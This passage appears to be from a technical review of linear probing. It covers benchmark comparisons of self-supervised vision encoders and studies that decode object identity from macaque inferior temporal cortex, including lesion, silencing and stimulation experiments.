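Unlike OverFeat, which learned from labels, a *self-supervised* network learns from a task whose answers come from the images themselves. In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) trained networks either to reorder the shuffled pieces of a photograph or to predict the colours of a greyscale one. To compare the networks, they fitted linear SVMs on Pascal VOC, using features from each network's best-performing layer and choosing C by three-fold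 cross-validation. For a collection of more than two million scenes, they trained the linear classifiers by stochastic gradient descent instead, which updates the weights after each small batch of images.

Dataset size helps explain why logistic probes largely replaced SVMs. *Learning Visual Representations with Caption Annotations* (2020) used SVMs with 8,192 features per image on two smaller collections. Storing and fitting that many features for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images was too demanding (they would fill about 42 gigabytes at four bytes per number), so the paper used 2,048 features and logistic regression for ImageNet. The switch was probably made more for convenience than on principle, since the hinge loss also works with small batches and the two losses had performed similarly on brain data.

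### Scores of current encoders

The table gives linear-probe results from *DINOv3* (2025) for five large encoders. PEcore and SigLIP 2 were trained on images paired with text, and the other three on images alone. All five are vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches and compute features for each patch. Many vision transformers also have a *class token*, an extra set of features that can summarise the whole image.

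| Encoder | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ADE20k segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 38.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 42.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 55.9 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 66.4 | 49.5 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 77.1 | 69.7 | 42.7 |

The first three columns give the percentage of images that a probe trained on ImageNet classifies correctly. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set for the same classes, and ObjectNet contains deliberately difficult pictures. For ADE20k, a separate linear probe labels each patch of a scene, and the score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

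PEcore leads DINOv3 by 0.9 points on the ImageNet validation images but by only 0.2 on ImageNet-V2, and it trails by 17 points on ADE20k. Its whole-image features are excellent for naming the main object, but its patch features are much less useful for finding where things are. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the training method.

### Choices that can change the order

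The ranking of encoders can depend on where in the network the classifier reads their features. Razavian's team found that accuracy on Pascal VOC rose through OverFeat's layers until the last two, where it fell. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic probes at eight points inside every block of layers in 15 vision transformers, using 18 datasets. On a dataset of aircraft models, the final block's output gave 78.9% for a mid-sized DINOv3 and 74.1% for AIMv2, an encoder trained to predict images and text piece by piece. At the activations inside the same block, AIMv2 led 77.9% to 77.1%. With each encoder read at its best point, DINOv3 led 83.0% to 77.9%.

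The team picked the best points by test accuracy, which somewhat inflates those last two figures. The activations usually have more dimensions than the block's output, which may account for part of the change. Across datasets, the gain from reading the best point was larger where the standard probe made more errors (rank correlation 0.87). Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a probe that scores 99.6% has almost no room to improve.

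**Pooling.** A probe needs one list of numbers per image, but a transformer produces one per patch. The simplest solution is to average them. If an object covers a tenth of the patches, its features then get only a tenth of the weight. An *attentive probe* learns which patches to use. With xₙ as the features of patch n, it replaces the plain average by Σ aₙxₙ, where

aₙ = exp(u·xₙ) / Σₘ exp(u·xₘ)

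and u is a learned vector. The probe may learn several such vectors. Because the weights aₙ depend on the features, the result is no longer a linear function of the patch features, and higher accuracy is weaker evidence of linear separability.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compared linear and attentive probes on ImageNet. For a masked autoencoder (MAE), a network trained to fill in hidden patches of an image, accuracy rose from 67.7% with a linear probe on the class token to 75.6% with an attentive probe. For BYOL, which is trained to represent distorted views of the same photograph similarly, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 75.1%. MAE therefore went from 6.6 points behind BYOL to 0.5 points ahead. MAE's training does not require a single summary of the image, so its class token summarizes the image poorly.

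*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) compares probes fitted to 26 self-supervised encoders with and without normalising the features. Normalisation greatly improved the accuracy of SimSiam and MaskFeat, whose features have uneven scales, but made no difference to DINO, so leaving it out can change the ranking.

**Dimension and number of labels.** In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) extract features in two ways from the same small transformer, trained with MUGS. The table compares this transformer with VICRegL, another self-supervised encoder.

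| Encoder | All ImageNet labels | 1% of labels | 3 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUGS, 1,536 features | 77.3% | 62.9% | 49.6% |
| MUGS, 384 features | 77.0% | 66.6% | 57.9% |
| VICRegL | 74.8% | 64.3% | 56.3% |

With the longer list of features, MUGS ranks above VICRegL on the full set of labels and below it on the two smaller sets. With the shorter list, MUGS ranks above VICRegL on all three sets. The extra features help a little when there are many labels, but the probe overfits to them when there are few.

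Changing only the number of labels can also reverse the ranking. When the probe used every ImageNet label, a wide convolutional network trained with SwAV scored 76% and a large transformer trained with MSN scored 74%. With three labels per class, the convolutional network scored 37% and the transformer 63%.

In other linear probes, as in an SVM, a fixed penalty on the weights regularises features of smaller numerical scale more strongly. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) gives an example from a regression probe. With a fixed penalty, the probe explained 88% of the variance in its target from a trained DINOv3 encoder and 33% from a copy with random weights. With the penalty chosen by cross-validation, it explained 91% and 66%, which reduced the advantage of training from 55 percentage points to 25.

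Recent practice varies considerably. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of retinal images, fits every encoder's probe with C = 1 and no standardisation, and warns that other settings could change close comparisons. *Growing to See* (2026) trains seven probes at different learning rates and reports the best accuracy on the ImageNet validation images. Choosing the best probe on the same images used to report accuracy inflates the score, though only slightly with 50,000 images. At 85% accuracy, the best of seven equally good probes would score about 0.2 points too high on average if their errors were independent. Their errors overlap heavily, so the inflation should be smaller, but the gap between PEcore and SigLIP 2 is also only 0.2 points.

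A published score may also be too low because the probe was not tuned enough. *CanViT* (2026) retrained linear probes for five smaller DINOv3 encoders and matched or exceeded the developers' best accuracy for all five.

Large differences tend to remain when the fitting procedure changes. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) compared its method, Bootleg, with an earlier one, I-JEPA, then repeated the comparison using I-JEPA's protocol, which trains 24 probes and keeps the best. Bootleg was still far ahead, by 71.7% to 59.2% for the smallest network.

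### Four sources of probe error

A probe can fail because the features don't allow a good flat boundary, or because it had too few labels to find one. Dubois's team separated these causes by comparing four error rates, each with one more limitation than the last:

- E₁ is the lowest error that any encoder of the given architecture could reach with a linear probe.
- E₂ is the error when the actual self-supervised method trains the encoder on unlimited images, and the probe has unlimited labels.
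- E₃ is the error when the probe has only a finite set of labels.
- E₄ is the error when the encoder, too, has learned from a finite set of images. This is the error that an ordinary evaluation measures.

The total is then

E₄ = E₁ + (E₂ − E₁) + (E₃ − E₂) + (E₄ − E₃).

Dubois and colleagues call the four terms *approximation*, *representation usability*, *probe generalisation* and *encoder generalisation* error. Usability error comes from features a linear probe can't use, and probe generalisation error comes from fitting the probe to limited data.

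Unlimited data is unavailable and retraining encoders takes a lot of compute, so the team estimated all four error rates without retraining any encoders. For E₁, they used the training error of a supervised network with the same architecture. For E₂, they used the probe's error on its own training images. For E₃, they fitted the probe to part of the ImageNet training set and tested it on the rest, which the encoder had seen but the probe had not. E₄ is the error on the usual test images.

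The table gives the terms in percentage points for five of their 169 encoders. DINO, like BYOL, learns to match different views of a photograph. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and the others are transformers.

| Encoder | Approximation | Usability | Probe generalisation | Encoder generalisation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, base | 1.0 | 20.4 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 34.0 |
| MAE, large | 0.6 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 3.4 | 25.7 |
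| MAE, huge | 0.0 | 6.0 | 14.5 | 3.5 | 24.0 |
| DINO, base | 1.0 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 23.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 3.3 | 25.8 |

The base-sized masked autoencoder's error rate is about 11 points higher than that of the DINO transformer of the same size, and the gap in usability error alone is larger than that. Larger masked autoencoders have much less usability error but more error from the probe's limited data.

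The large masked autoencoder and the DINO ResNet-50 have almost the same total error, but the masked autoencoder has less probe generalisation error and more error from other sources. With three labels per class, it does worse than the DINO model (69% error against 64%), although its lower probe generalisation error might suggest it would do better with few labels. That term was estimated using a probe trained on over a million labels, so it can't predict few-label accuracy by itself. A formula that combined the estimated error terms with the number of labels did much better, explaining 94% of the variance in accuracy for label counts left out of the fit.

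Among the best encoders of each year, usability error was once the largest component of total error, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019. Probe generalisation error has since become the largest, while the other two components have stayed small. Encoders with higher-dimensional features had lower usability error but higher probe generalisation error. Transformers had lower probe generalisation error than convolutional networks, and their usability error was no higher. The team trained only 14 of the encoders themselves, and published encoders differ in many ways at once, so these patterns may not all be causal.

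If the regulariser causes training errors, the usability estimate also counts them as failures of the features. But a probe on a few thousand features can't fit arbitrary labels for 1.28 million images, so a low usability error does reflect the features.

### Does linear accuracy predict accuracy after fine-tuning?

*Fine-tuning* continues to train the whole network on the new labels, so the features change along with the classifier. Masked autoencoders made researchers doubt that linear accuracy was a good guide to accuracy after fine-tuning. In the attentive-probing comparison, a base-sized masked autoencoder scored 67.7% on ImageNet with a linear probe, and a DINO transformer of the same size scored 77.3%. After fine-tuning, the masked autoencoder scored 83.6% and the DINO network 82.8%. *CODI* (2026) lists 83.6% for the fine-tuned DINO network, so fine-tuning may only close the gap rather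 than reverse it. SimMIM, another method that hides image patches, scored only 51.5% with a linear probe but 83.8% after fine-tuning.

One explanation is that these networks represent the classes in a form that a linear probe can't use but that fine-tuning makes explicit. The high usability error of the masked autoencoders fits this. But fine-tuning used all of ImageNet's more than one million labels, from which a network can also learn information its features lacked. Equal accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the frozen features contained equal information.

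Marks's team attribute most of the divergence to architecture. When the DINO and MoCo-v3 methods were used to train a transformer instead of a ResNet-50, fine-tuned accuracy rose relative to linear accuracy. Masked methods mostly use transformers, so earlier comparisons had confused the effect of the training method with that of the architecture. Architecture can't explain why fine-tuning adds about 16 points to the base-sized MAE and about 6 to the base-sized DINO, though, because both are transformers with the same patch size.

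The same team also tested how well ImageNet scores predict the ranking of encoders on eleven other datasets. Linear accuracy was the best predictor on average, with a rank correlation of 0.85. It predicted fine-tuned accuracy on the other datasets better than fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet did, though accuracy after fine-tuning on 10% of the ImageNet labels predicted it best. All 26 encoders were trained on ImageNet and had one of two architectures, so the correlation may be lower for a more varied group.

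Linear classifiers can rank networks differently from fine-tuning. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) tested networks on tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. With linear probes, a network taken from an image generator averaged 43.3% and beat two self-supervised networks. After fine-tuning, both self-supervised networks scored well above it. The study calls linear evaluation a poor proxy for how few examples a network needs to learn a new task.

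In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested encoders that supply images to a language model. They pretrained the same encoder for different lengths of time, then trained each version jointly with a language model, using the same amount of computation for each joint training run. Increasing pretraining computation more than sixfold raised the encoder's linear accuracy on ImageNet from 80.4% to 84.4%. But the combined model answered questions about images best after the shortest pretraining, and it did just as well with an encoder that had not been pretrained.

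Joint training changes the encoder, so the 84.4% applies to features that the final model no longer has. The questions also covered charts and printed text, which ImageNet classification hardly tests. Brown and colleagues trained both stages on the same images, so an encoder pretrained on additional data might still help.

### The case for frozen features

Linear evaluation takes little compute because the experimenter can compute the features once, store them, and fit as many probes as they like. Its results also depend less on the skill of the person doing the fitting. Fine-tuning involves many more decisions, and the two published fine-tuning figures for DINO differ by 0.8 points, as much as the supposed lead of the masked autoencoder. Most importantly, a linear probe tests the features the network has already learned, whereas fine-tuning tests how good a starting point the network is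 for further training.

According to the 2019 benchmark study, nobody would choose a linear probe in practice unless their computing infrastructure required it, because fine-tuning is more accurate even with 1,000 examples. This objection is strong if the experimenter plans to fine-tune, but many users now keep a large encoder frozen so that one set of features can serve several tasks. *DINOv3* reports an object detector with 100 million trainable parameters on top of the frozen seven-billion-parameter encoder. The detector scored 65.6 on a standard detection test, and the best of four systems with fine-tuned encoders scored 65.4.

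That detector is far from linear, so its success is better evidence for freezing the encoder than for ranking encoders with a linear probe. Someone choosing an encoder to keep frozen should test it with the kind of decoder, and about the number of labels, they intend to use. Someone who plans to fine-tune can follow the result from Marks and colleagues and compare the candidates after fine-tuning on a tenth of the labels, which is much less work than using them all.

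## Whether the brain or network uses what the decoder finds

An engineer can use whatever a linear probe finds in a frozen encoder's features, but an experimenter can't choose how the brain reads IT. According to *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe* (Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto, 2025), IT sends signals to perirhinal cortex, the medial temporal lobe, frontal cortex and subcortical regions. Any of these might weight IT's neurons differently from an SVM, or ignore the information the SVM relies on.

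High decoding accuracy shows only what information a later brain area could read out. To claim that the animal does read it out, researchers need to link the neural activity to behaviour. The decoder should do well and badly on the same tasks as the animal, and interfering with the neurons should change what the animal does.

### Sixty-four tests of object recognition

Overall accuracy is weak evidence linking a decoder to behaviour because it rises with the number of neurons sampled. A decoder given enough neurons from an early visual area might match a person's average score without reflecting how the person does the task. Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, therefore compared decoders with people on the pattern of scores across 64 tests.

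The study used 5,760 images of 64 computer-generated objects, eight in each of eight categories, on random natural backgrounds. At the lowest of three levels of variation, each object had a fixed view, size and position. At the highest, it could turn by up to 90 degrees either way about each axis, and its size and position also varied. The 104 participants saw images for 100 milliseconds each and then picked one of eight pictures, which showed eight categories, eight cars or eight faces.

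Eight targets, three kinds of choice and three levels of variation gave 72 values of d′. Majaj and colleagues dropped the eight values for identifying faces at the highest variation, where people were only guessing, leaving 64. The average d′ was 3.46 for categories, 1.49 for cars and 0.50 for faces. For an unbiased choice between two equally common answers, these averages correspond to about 96%, 77% and 60% correct.

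Two macaques viewed the same images while fixating a dot. The team recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, the same numbers as in Cadieu and colleagues' comparison with deep networks, and averaged each site's response over at least 28 presentations. They fitted three kinds of decoder:

- a linear SVM, fitted one-versus-rest;
- a correlation decoder, which compares a new response with the average training response for each target;
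- single-site decoders, such as one that uses only the best site for each test.

Most analyses used an SVM with C fixed at 50,000 and responses standardised on the training images. A C this large gives close to a hard margin when the training images are separable. C probably matters little to the main result, because the correlation decoder does not use it and also reproduced the human pattern from IT.

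*Consistency* is the rank correlation between a decoder's 64 d′ values and those of the pooled human observers. Individual people's consistency with the pool has a median of 0.929 and a 68% interval from 0.882 to 0.957. A decoder within that interval resembles the pool about as closely as an individual person does.

Decoders using about 100 or more IT sites reached this range. Decoders of V4, pixels and a simulated V1 never did, with any decoding rule or number of units the team tried. The V4 decoders did better than people on some low-variation tests and much worse on high-variation tests. Adding V4 sites raised the scores but didn't correct this pattern.

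V4 neurons have small receptive fields, so the recorded sites may have missed off-centre objects. Majaj and colleagues checked this with 32 tests that kept the objects at the centre of the image. Consistency was 0.868 for IT, close to the human median of 0.887 on these tests, but −0.196 for V4. The V4 decoder beat the pooled observers on 12 of the 32 tests, so a lack of information in the recordings can't explain its low consistency.

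The team also tried more elaborate readouts of IT. Consistency did not improve when they divided the 100-millisecond response into bins as short as 10 milliseconds, or when they preserved the correlations between sites on single trials. Spike timing and correlations could still play a role, but a weighted sum of average firing rates was enough for these tests.

### From 168 sites to 60,000 neurons

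The IT decoders needed fewer sites to match the pattern of human scores than to match the scores themselves. By extending the curve relating accuracy to the number of sites, Majaj and colleagues estimated that 529 IT sites would match both the pattern and the median human d′. V4 would need about 22,000 sites to reach that d′ and would still give the wrong pattern.

An animal has to recognise an object from one presentation, whereas each site's response was an average over many. By treating every presentation as if it came from a separate site, the team estimated that about 60 single-presentation sites do the work of one averaged site. Most sites also pooled several neurons. A comparison with 16 isolated neurons suggested that it takes about two single neurons to replace one site. The estimate is then

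529 × 2 × 60 ≈ 63,000,

which Majaj and colleagues round to 60,000. This is under 1% of the roughly 10 million neurons thought to send signals out of IT. It assumes about 40 training images per object, and a decoder with fewer examples would need more neurons.

The factor of 60 is the weakest part of the estimate because it assumes that noise is independent between neurons. Suppose 60,000 neurons all respond more strongly to the same class and together give a d′ of 5 when their noise is independent. If every pair had a noise correlation of 1/60,000, d′ would fall to about 3.5. Shared noise lowers d′ less when neurons prefer opposite classes, because a decoder can subtract much of it. The team's test of correlations used only about 100 sites, too few to detect effects this small.

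The behavioural match is also limited because it compares human behaviour with recordings from macaque neurons, which assumes that both species find the same tests hard. The close match supports that assumption, but if decoding from IT had not matched human behaviour, it would have been unclear whether the decoder or the assumption was wrong.

Each d′ is also an average over many images, so high consistency doesn't establish that the decoder and a person make errors on the same images. The 64 tests fall into eight groups of eight, such as cars at medium variation. If the groups didn't overlap in difficulty, a decoder that ranked the groups correctly but scrambled the tests within each would still have a consistency of about 0.98. Real groups do overlap, and V4's failure shows that the ranking isn't trivial.

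A model fitted to one set of behaviour is more convincing if it also predicts a change in behaviour, which is a harder test than matching fixed scores. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (Jia, Hong and DiCarlo, 2021) combines an existing model of how IT activity leads to object choices with a model of how experience changes single IT neurons, and uses the combination to predict how people's recognition changes after unsupervised visual experience. The test still compares people with monkey neurons.

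### When the solution appears in IT

Researchers at MIT later compared IT with behaviour image by image, recording from 424 sites while two monkeys identified objects. The 1,320 images showed ten kinds of object, some partly hidden. The researchers chose 266 "challenge" images, on which the monkeys' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than that of a linear readout of AlexNet, and 149 control images, on which the difference was at most 0.4.

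Linear SVMs were trained on IT activity in successive 10-millisecond windows. An image's *solution time* was the moment when the decoder first became as accurate as the monkeys on that image. The median was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 milliseconds for challenge images. The decoder reached the monkeys' accuracy on about 97% of control images and 91% of challenge images.

IT began responding to both sets at almost the same time, with a median difference of 0.17 milliseconds, so a late start doesn't explain the delay. The researchers suggest that challenge images need extra processing through recurrent connections, which send signals back to earlier areas or between neurons in the same area. AlexNet has no such connections. Its features explained about 44% of the explainable variance in IT responses at around 100 milliseconds, but less than 20% at later times, when the decoder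 was correctly classifying many of the challenge images.

If behaviour depends on these later responses, cutting processing short should impair performance most on challenge images. To test this, the researchers replaced the picture with a scrambled image after a set delay. With a delay of 67 milliseconds, the monkeys' d′ was 0.81 lower on challenge images than on control images. With a delay of 267 milliseconds, d′ did not differ measurably between the two sets. The scrambled image presumably affects many visual areas, so the result supports the importance of late processing but doesn't show that it happens in IT.

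Reaction times are weaker evidence. Monkeys responded about 12 milliseconds more slowly to challenge images, and people about 25. But the monkeys didn't see their two options until 200 milliseconds after the image appeared, and by then the decoder could usually identify the object from IT activity for both sets of images.

These results complicate the simple readout that matched the 64 test averages. Decoders trained on activity at about 100 to 130 milliseconds did not generalise to later activity. A downstream brain area that applied one fixed set of weights to one fixed time window would therefore combine early and late responses in a way that works better for some images than for others.

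### Why large weights don't identify the important neurons

Even when a decoder matches behaviour, a large weight on a neuron does not show that the animal relies on that neuron. Kriegeskorte and Douglas illustrate this with two fMRI voxels whose noise is correlated. One carries information about the class, and the other carries only noise. A linear decoder gives the second voxel a substantial negative weight because subtracting its signal cancels noise in the first.

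The earlier example of neurons A and B has the same structure. A carries the label plus a fluctuation and B carries only the fluctuation, so the best readout, A − B, has weights of 1 and −1. A map of absolute weights would make the two neurons look equally informative, although a decoder using B alone can't do better than chance.

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed converting weights into a pattern that shows which channels vary with the decoder's output. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the responses and w is the weight vector, the pattern is proportional to Σw. A has variance 2, B has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so

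Σw = (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0).

The pattern correctly assigns all the class signal to A, but B still helps the decoder: without it, accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. The weights describe how this decoder combines the neurons and the pattern describes where its signal appears, but neither shows whether the brain subtracts B.

The choice between an L1 and an L2 penalty also affects which neurons get large weights. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, describe simulations in which Anderson and Oates found that almost any voxel could rank among the "most informative". Anderson and Oates conclude in *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* that trained classifiers are not a reliable guide to what information the brain uses or where it is.

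About 19% of the IT sites in Majaj and colleagues' data were probably in face patches, small regions whose neurons respond more to faces than to other objects. Among the 5% of sites with the largest decoder weights, 87.5% were likely face-patch sites when the task was to detect a face, but only 12.5% were when the task was to tell faces apart. Majaj and colleagues suggest from this that telling faces apart may not depend on the face patches alone.

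That may be right, but the heavily weighted sites could have been cancelling noise, and 5% of 168 is only about eight sites. Majaj and colleagues ran a more direct test by refitting the decoder using only likely face-patch sites. They found no significant change in how well it matched human scores on the face tests. This result neither supports nor rules out the idea that only face patches contribute to these tasks.

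### Does decoding show what a brain area represents?

In a broader objection, the philosophers Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) reject what they call the "Decoder's Dictum", the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence about what information a pattern represents. Gessell and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that successful decoding still leaves a gap between the information the decoder uses and the information the brain represents.

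Gessell and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who shows people living and non-living things, trains a classifier to distinguish the responses in a brain region, and concludes that the region represents living things. By coincidence, all the living things were small and all the non-living things were large. A second neuroscientist relabels the same data by size and gets the same accuracy. The decoder's performance therefore can't show whether the region represents living things or size.

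Researchers could respond by running another experiment with elephants and teaspoons. Gessell and colleagues agree that this is good practice, but argue that some other category could always match the new labels just as well. That is true in principle, but it applies to most attempts to infer a cause from data. Each new set of images still rules out particular alternatives, and random backgrounds rule out the scene as an explanation.

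Part of the disagreement is about what "representation" means. Robinson, Quek and Carlson (2023), in *Visual Representations*, use the word for any neural pattern associated with a given state, but note that others require the pattern to matter for behaviour. Decoding alone can establish a representation in the first sense but not the second, so the objection succeeds under the second definition. The claim that a linear readout *could* extract the information holds under both.

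A decoder must be more accurate to explain behaviour than to show that a signal contains information. Robinson and colleagues argue that reliable decoding at about 60%, where chance is 50%, is still evidence that the signal contains information. But if the animal is right 95% of the time, a decoder with 60% accuracy can't by itself account for its behaviour. The missing accuracy might come from unrecorded neurons or from a different brain area.

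An experimenter can also decode the animal's choice instead of the object. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that the decoder then runs in the same direction as the brain, from neural activity to behaviour, but that such studies are rare. Repeated presentations of one difficult image are especially useful because the object stays the same while the choice varies. If IT activity predicts the choice across those repeats, image content can't explain the relationship. Signals returning to IT from a decision made elsewhere could still explain it, so the experimenter has to intervene on IT activity to test whether it affects the choice.

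### Silencing and stimulating IT

Removing part of IT can impair object recognition. *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE* (2018) reports that monkeys without TE, the front part of IT, were significantly less accurate than controls at sorting similar, partly masked images into categories. Monkeys without rhinal cortex, which includes perirhinal cortex, did as well as controls. Perirhinal cortex may untangle information from IT in some tasks, but it doesn't seem necessary for this one.

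The masks were important because a monkey without TE might otherwise memorise one distinguishing detail, such as the shape of a tail. Animals can also adapt in other ways in the weeks after surgery. Temporary silencing leaves less time for this and lets the experimenter test the same animal with the area active and with it silenced.

*A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* (2017) reports 11 sessions in which the experimenters silenced ML, one of the face patches, with the drug muscimol. The monkeys became worse at detecting faces, with much less effect on detecting bodies or shoes. Their performance was back to normal the next day. Infusing the drug into the surrounding cortex instead had no detectable effect. A general loss of attention or eyesight would have impaired all three tasks, so the specific deficit is good evidence that normal face detection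 depends on ML.

Silencing the face patch ML gives weaker evidence about which neurons later areas read. *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit* (2022) combined silencing with fMRI and found that silencing ML significantly reduced responses to faces in all the other face patches measured. The monkeys' deficit could therefore come from the loss of ML's output or from the disruption of another patch that later areas read directly.

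An area may also be necessary only because the rest of the brain works poorly when that area suddenly goes quiet. To check this, *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* proposes silencing an area briefly, then keeping it silent until the animal recovers, and finally silencing it briefly again. If brief silencing no longer affects the recovered animal, the area probably had only a supporting role at the start. If the deficit returns, the area probably contributes to the computation itself. The design controls the neurons with light, so the same animal can undergo both brief and prolonged silencing.

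Stimulation experiments test whether activity in IT affects perception. The 2008 review *Cortical mechanisms of sensory learning and object recognition* describes an experiment in which stimulating face-selective parts of IT made monkeys more likely to report a face. In *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* (2024), Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues trained macaques to detect and report pulses of light delivered to IT. In this kind of experiment, the experimenter doesn't have to guess in advance what the stimulation will look like to the animal.

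None of these experiments tests whether the animal uses a particular SVM's weights. In the two-neuron example, stimulating neuron B alone would make an animal that reads A − B choose the negative class more often, but would not change the choices of an animal that reads only A. For a whole population, stimulation that changes the responses by a vector δ changes the decoder's score by w·δ. If the animal uses similar weights, w·δ should predict how much its choices shift. Majaj and colleagues suggest using their model to predict the effects of manipulating IT in this way.

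### Removing a direction from a network

A researcher can carry out a much more precise version of this experiment on an artificial network. If u is a decoder's weight vector scaled to length 1, replacing every representation x with

x′ = x − (u·x)u

removes all variation along u and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on x′ and measures whether its answers get worse.

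We can treat neurons A and B as two features of a network layer whose next stage computes one weighted sum and compares it with zero. The table shows the accuracy of three possible next stages before and after removing a direction.

| Next stage reads | Intact | After removing the direction of A − B | After removing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| A | 84% | 69% | 50% |
| A + B | 69% | 69% | 50% |

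The best decoder uses A − B, but removing that direction also lowers the accuracy of a next stage that uses only A, because A is partly aligned with the removed direction. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network computes the same weighted sum as the decoder. If the next stage uses A + B instead, its weights are perpendicular to the removed direction, so the removal doesn't change its output.

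Removing the decoder's direction doesn't erase the class information either. Both coordinates then equal half the label plus the fluctuation, so a newly fitted linear decoder still gets 69% right. Removing A, the direction in which the class means differ, leaves only noise. In general, if the two classes have the same mean, a linear readout can use only differences in the shape of their distributions, such as the unequal spread in the earlier example.

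Removing the class direction from a network's features can harm its answers because class information is lost or because any change to the features does damage. One control is to remove an unrelated direction with the same variance. If this harms the answers just as much, the harm isn't specific to the class. If removing the class direction has no effect, the network may still have used it, because another route through the network can supply the same information.

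Changing a feature's value can be more informative than deleting it, because if the network uses the feature, the change should produce a particular wrong answer. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange days and months in circles. They also intervened on those circles in two models, which affected the models' answers to questions about adding days or months. This is evidence that the models use the circles for this arithmetic.

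*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) intervenes on networks fitted to cortical recordings. To imitate silencing with light, the researchers feed a strong 40-millisecond current to a simulated area's inhibitory neurons, which suppress their neighbours, and then compare how different networks respond. The recordings came from a task with whisker and sound stimuli, but the same approach could test models of IT. If a network's features support the same linear readout as IT, silencing the units that correspond to ML should also reduce its accuracy on faces, but much less on bodies and shoes.
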